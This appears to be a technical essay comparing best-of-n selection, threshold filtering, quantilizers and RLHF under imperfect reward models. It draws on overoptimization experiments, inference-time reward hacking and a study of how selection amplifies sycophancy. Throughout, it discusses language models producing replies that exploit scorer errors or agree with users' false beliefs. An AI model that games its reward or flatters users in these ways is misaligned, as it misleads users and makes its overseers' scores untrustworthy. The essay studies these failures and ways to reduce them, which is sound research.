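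A threshold filter acts as a quantilizer on drafts, but with a fixed threshold, $q$ changes with the prompt. The filter is a 0.1-quantilizer on a prompt where 10% of drafts pass and a 0.001-quantilizer on one where 0.1% pass. The protection is therefore weakest on prompts where few drafts pass. An operator who wants equal protection on every prompt could draw 20 drafts and show one of the top two at random. No reply would then become more than ten times as likely as it is without selection, though both of the top two may be poor when good drafts are rare.

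Lawrence Chan quoted Taylor's main theorem in the comments on Buck's post. Suppose a policy may cause at most $t$ times the expected harm of the base distribution, however harm is measured. Among policies that meet this limit, the quantilizer with $q = 1/t$ gets the highest expected score.

One possible measure of harm counts a single reply as harmful and all others as harmless, so the condition forbids making any reply more than $t$ times as likely. The best plan within that limit makes replies exactly $t$ times as likely, starting with the highest-scoring, until their probabilities add up to 1. This happens once they cover a share $1/t$ of the original probability. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

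The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in 20 of a policy's drafts is harmful, a guarantee that limits the increase to a factor of 20 still allows every reply to be harmful.

### Errors that waste selection and errors that reverse it

The $1/a$ bound describes the worst case, and many scoring errors do much less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several ways in which a measure can fail once people optimise for it. In the mildest, the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normal with mean zero, a draft with score $s$ has an expected quality of

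$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When true quality and the scorer's error have equal variances, stricter selection always improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

True quality falls only if the scorer's errors among the highest-scoring answers differ from its errors elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strict selection then picks answers far longer than any in that data.

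The same scorer can produce both the benefit and the harm. For example, suppose the score equals a draft's true quality, which follows $N(0,1)$, except that one draft in 100,000 is a trick reply that scores higher than all others but has a quality of −10.

| Drafts in best-of-n | Chance of showing the trick reply | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.016% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.11 |
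| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 60,000 | 45% | −2.2 |

Quality peaks at about 2,000 drafts and then declines. An ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss the problem, since the scorer ranks 99.998% of random pairs correctly.

### The decline measured with a synthetic judge

Researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of replies to trace such a curve with real models, and human labels are too expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

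The gold score first rose and then fell, for both best-of-n and RL. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much of the proxy's early gain is real, and $\gamma$ reflects how quickly the proxy goes wrong as selection gets stricter. Larger proxies had a smaller $\gamma$. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when tested up to $n = 60{,}000$.

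By the first formula, the gain from best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, the gain would last until 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. An operator who draws somewhat too many drafts therefore loses little on average, though a few replies could still be terrible.

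RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, as Chan noted, and also to produce the same damage. The two methods' gold scores were much closer at equal proxy scores than at equal divergence. RL's gold score lagged behind that of best-of-n at first but reached a higher peak.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A better policy, such as a chatbot that already behaves well, thus has less to gain from the same scorer but is no safer from the scorer's errors. Adding a KL penalty to RL did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It worked like stopping the training early, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

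The gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment doesn't measure the errors people make. If raters like confident nonsense, a gold model trained on their choices will score it highly too, and the measured curve won't show this as a failure. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to stop holding for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer, which theirs could not.

### Finding the point where quality peaks

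Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold. They compare best-of-$n$ to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. Their main theorem is that as $n$ grows, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose quality is 1 for drafts between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Average quality then rises to 0.61 with 3 drafts, falls to 0.05 with 45 and rises to 0.99 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises, as in the table with the trick reply.

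When there is a single peak, an operator can look for it. The method of Khalaf and colleagues, HedgeTune, needs a sample of drafts with both the scorer's ratings and trustworthy ones, perhaps from a model too expensive to run on every request. It converts the scorer's ratings to percentiles $u$, writes $q(u)$ for the true quality at each percentile, and solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

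The left-hand side is the rate at which average quality changes with $n$, so the solution is the $n$ at which average quality peaks. HedgeTune can miss this peak if its sample contains no examples of a rare error. In the trick-reply example, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 drafts contains no tricks, in which case HedgeTune would find no peak.

Their other remedies make selection less strict. Soft best-of-n still draws $n$ drafts but picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. At $\lambda = 0$ every draft has an equal chance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a test with 60,000 replies to one prompt, the researchers made the scorer wrong only about the top 5%. From about 50 drafts, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ still beat the ordinary version by roughly 10%. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences,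 as Gao and colleagues had done. Where the small model's scores always conflicted with the large one's, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, or no selection at all.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of drafts and shows the one with the highest score. If scores are spread evenly, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal RLHF policy with the same mean score. An operator can therefore try different strengths of RLHF without retraining, as long as generating the required number of drafts is practical.

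More preference data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. In the model, $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ replies. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, selection beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the maximum gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this threshold by only 2.3 nats and the maximum gain by 12%.

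Real reward models generalise to replies they have never seen, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but experiments also found slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of $\ln M$, for both best-of-n and an idealised version of RLHF. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted much worse.

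### When best-of-n is close to the best possible

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* studies how well any selection method can do with an imperfect scorer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the policy's own drafts. For a threshold filter that accepts a fraction $a$ of drafts, the average error on the replies shown can reach $\varepsilon/\sqrt{a}$, which is $1.01\varepsilon$ for the backstop and $110\varepsilon$ for the filter that accepts one draft in 12,000. The paper proves that every selection method has a similar problem. In the worst case, a method must lose at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in quality when competing with a policy whose coverage is $C$.

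For best-of-n, the loss is at most about

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

leaving out constants and with quality measured from 0 to 1. The first part shrinks because more drafts are more likely to include a good one. The second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the scorer overrates. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second part is 0.04 for 16 drafts, 0.32 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000, which is the whole scale. The paper constructs cases in which best-of-n really does almost this badly.

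Best-of-n is close to optimal if the operator chooses $n$ well and the policy it is compared with makes no reply more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is in a single draft. For example, a random pick from the truly best 5% of drafts makes no reply more than 20 times as likely, and the right $n$ for matching it is around $20 \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 90 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Against policies that strongly favour a few rare replies, best-of-n can fall short whatever $n$ is. In the worst case its loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best methods achieve $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

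The paper's own method is a form of rejection sampling with a gentler acceptance rule. A draft's chance of acceptance is proportional to

$$\max\{0,\; r(x,y) - \lambda\},$$

where the software estimates the cut-off $\lambda$ from a first batch of drafts. A draft twice as far above the cut-off is twice as likely to pass, whereas the ideal RLHF policy would favour it exponentially. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so extra drafts can't push quality below a guaranteed level. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the new method levelled off. The operator still has to choose the caution setting without knowing $\varepsilon$.

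Hosseini and colleagues compare drafts in pairs instead of giving each one a score. This helps when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no score can represent. The software then picks a draft at random from a mix that no other draft in the batch beats on average. Their guarantee still worsens in proportion to both the comparison model's error and the largest coverage any policy could have.

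### Agreement with users' mistakes

A scorer's errors can also be small and common. Chatbots often agree with a user's false belief, a failing known as sycophancy, and raters sometimes prefer replies that do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what selection does with such a preference. Let $g$ be 1 for a reply that endorses the mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. Best-of-n changes the share of sycophantic replies by exactly

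$$n \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; u^{\,n-1}\big),$$

where $u$ is the percentile of a draft's score and the covariance is over the original policy's drafts. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy is similar, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $u^{n-1}$ and a normalising constant in place of $n$. In both cases, sycophancy increases if sycophantic drafts are overrepresented among those with the highest scores.

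For a threshold filter, the change is $\mathrm{Cov}(g,c)/a$, where $c$ is 1 for accepted drafts and 0 for rejected ones. Suppose 30% of drafts endorse the user's mistake and the rest correct it. A lenient filter that accepts 99% of the endorsements and 97% of the corrections raises the share of endorsements to 30.4%. A strict filter that accepts 2% of the endorsements and 1% of the corrections raises it to 46%. If the policy almost always corrects the mistake, neither filter raises the share by much.

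Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When best-of-n selected from ordinary drafts, the selected replies became more sycophantic on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the same model before RL.

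Selection helped on most prompts, so an average over all of them could hide the damage on the others. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the response agrees with a user who is wrong. This requires a second model that detects agreement reliably, and a strict filter would select for that model's errors too.

### Whether filtering distorts less than RLHF

The bounds favour filtering, but Gao and colleagues found similar results at equal scores. The comments on Buck's 2022 post contain the fullest argument about which to believe. A researcher writing as davidad began it in four steps:

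1. Human feedback has systematic errors, such as a preference for impressive but invented answers over "I don't know".
2. In text from the internet, the things raters look for, such as careful reasoning, tend to go along with things they can't easily check, such as consistency with the facts. A language model trained on that text preserves some of this correlation.
3. RL pushes the model to produce what raters look for, which can break the correlation.
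4. A filter only chooses among the model's drafts, so the correlation survives.

In a simple example from Erik Jenner, a draft's rating and true quality are normally distributed with a correlation of, say, 0.8. The best-rated of 1,000 drafts is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in rating and 2.6 in quality. Training could instead raise every rating by 3.24 standard deviations without changing quality.

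Sam Marks's three-component mixture from earlier shows how RL might do this. The remaining component makes replies true but not persuasive. Raters can measure only persuasiveness, so RL gives all the weight to the component that is only persuasive. With the earlier numbers, and a mean of 1 for the component that is only true, an average draft scores 0.67 for truth. A filter that selects drafts with a persuasiveness of 3 raises the average truth score to 1.5, while RL reaches the same persuasiveness with a truth score of 0.

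Buck replied that with a KL penalty, the ideal RLHF solution reweights the original model's replies, as filtering does, and which reweighting does more damage depends on how ratings relate to true quality. Chan agreed, provided the scorer does not hugely overrate any reply. Davidad had not realised that RLHF used such a penalty, and felt "slightly better" about RLHF after learning this.

Paul Christiano attributed the difference to a limit on Marks's model. Its three weights must add up to one, so it can't become more persuasive and more truthful at once. A filter gets around this limit by drawing many drafts and keeping a lucky one. Christiano argued that, with a KL penalty, only a limit of this sort can make RL and filtering differ in this way. Marks thought another limit was the important one, namely that no setting of the model's weights can represent the reweighted distribution. Marks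 also doubted that the example explained the failures people had seen in RLHF, since best-of-n also suffers from overoptimization, but not in the example.

In Chan's example of a huge scoring error, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. A filter that accepts rewards above 99 passes about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so users see the bad sentence once in 10,000 replies. The filter makes this one-in-a-million sentence 100 times as likely, which is the most the $1/a$ bound allows.

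For RL, Chan considered it very hard or impossible to find a KL penalty that works. At $\beta \approx 7{,}200$, the ideal policy writes the adversarial sentence half the time, while the average reward of its ordinary sentences has risen only from 50 to 50.1. With any smaller $\beta$, it writes the adversarial sentence more often. Clipping all rewards at 100 would solve this particular problem, because the adversarial sentence would then receive the same reward as the best ordinary one.

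Chan also pointed out that RL with a KL penalty has its own guarantee. It produces the best policy against a range of reward functions close to the one the developer wrote down. RL therefore protects against modest errors but can fail completely on a large one, whereas a quantilizer protects against any error, but only up to a factor of $t$.

### Which arguments hold at which strictness

For a lenient filter, davidad's fourth step is true almost by definition. A filter that accepts 97.7% of drafts has too little influence to break or restore any correlation. If RLHF has made 40% of a chatbot's replies to mistaken users sycophantic, a lenient filter that reuses the same reward model will leave that share at 40% or raise it to 41% at most. The dispute over what RLHF does to the weights matters for the model that writes the drafts but has hardly any bearing on the filter.

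With a strict filter, the fourth step holds only if score and quality stay correlated among the very highest scores. In the trick-reply example, they agree on 99,999 drafts out of 100,000, yet best-of-60,000 gives worse results than no selection. In the thread, Rohin Shah similarly expected failures at the extremes to affect filtering more than RL, because RL can reach a high score by changing how the model works, whereas a filter has to draw increasingly extreme outputs.

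The measurements don't support a large advantage for strict filtering on average. Buck cited the finding by Gao and colleagues that filtering and RL gave similar true quality at equal proxy scores, and that RL reached the higher peak. Davidad answered that the gold model in that study corresponds to what raters click on, and that the worrying gap is between those clicks and what people would conclude after long, careful study. No experiment described here measures that gap. Jenner's and Marks's examples therefore show that RL can do more damage at the same score, but not that it usually does.

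Buck's reply also has a limit. It describes the ideal policy, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the KL penalty gave no better results than stopping early. The clear remaining advantage of strict filters is protection against rare, enormous overratings, because the $1/a$ bound doesn't depend on the size of the error, but even that protection is weak when the filter accepts one draft in 12,000.

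Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, discussed models that learn from rated text and then write a reply to match a requested rating, which resembles filtering by score. Steiner argued that requesting a high rating that people still reach regularly should exploit raters less than requesting the highest possible rating, but accepted that some exploitation remains and grows with the rating requested. For a threshold filter, this advice means accepting perhaps one draft in ten, so that no kind of draft becomes more than 10 times as common as it was before filtering.

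An operator who needs higher scores than that can combine moderate selection with RLHF, but the two distortions multiply. In the worked example, when the trained and filtered policy reaches a mean score of 4, training has made a reply with that score about 400 times as likely and the filter has multiplied that by 17. The combined factor is nearly 7,000, compared with 12,000 for the strict filter alone. For a bad reply that the scorer rates at 10, the combined factor is over a billion. Clipping rewards at 5 during training would limit the factor from training to about 3,000 and would barely change the rest of the policy.
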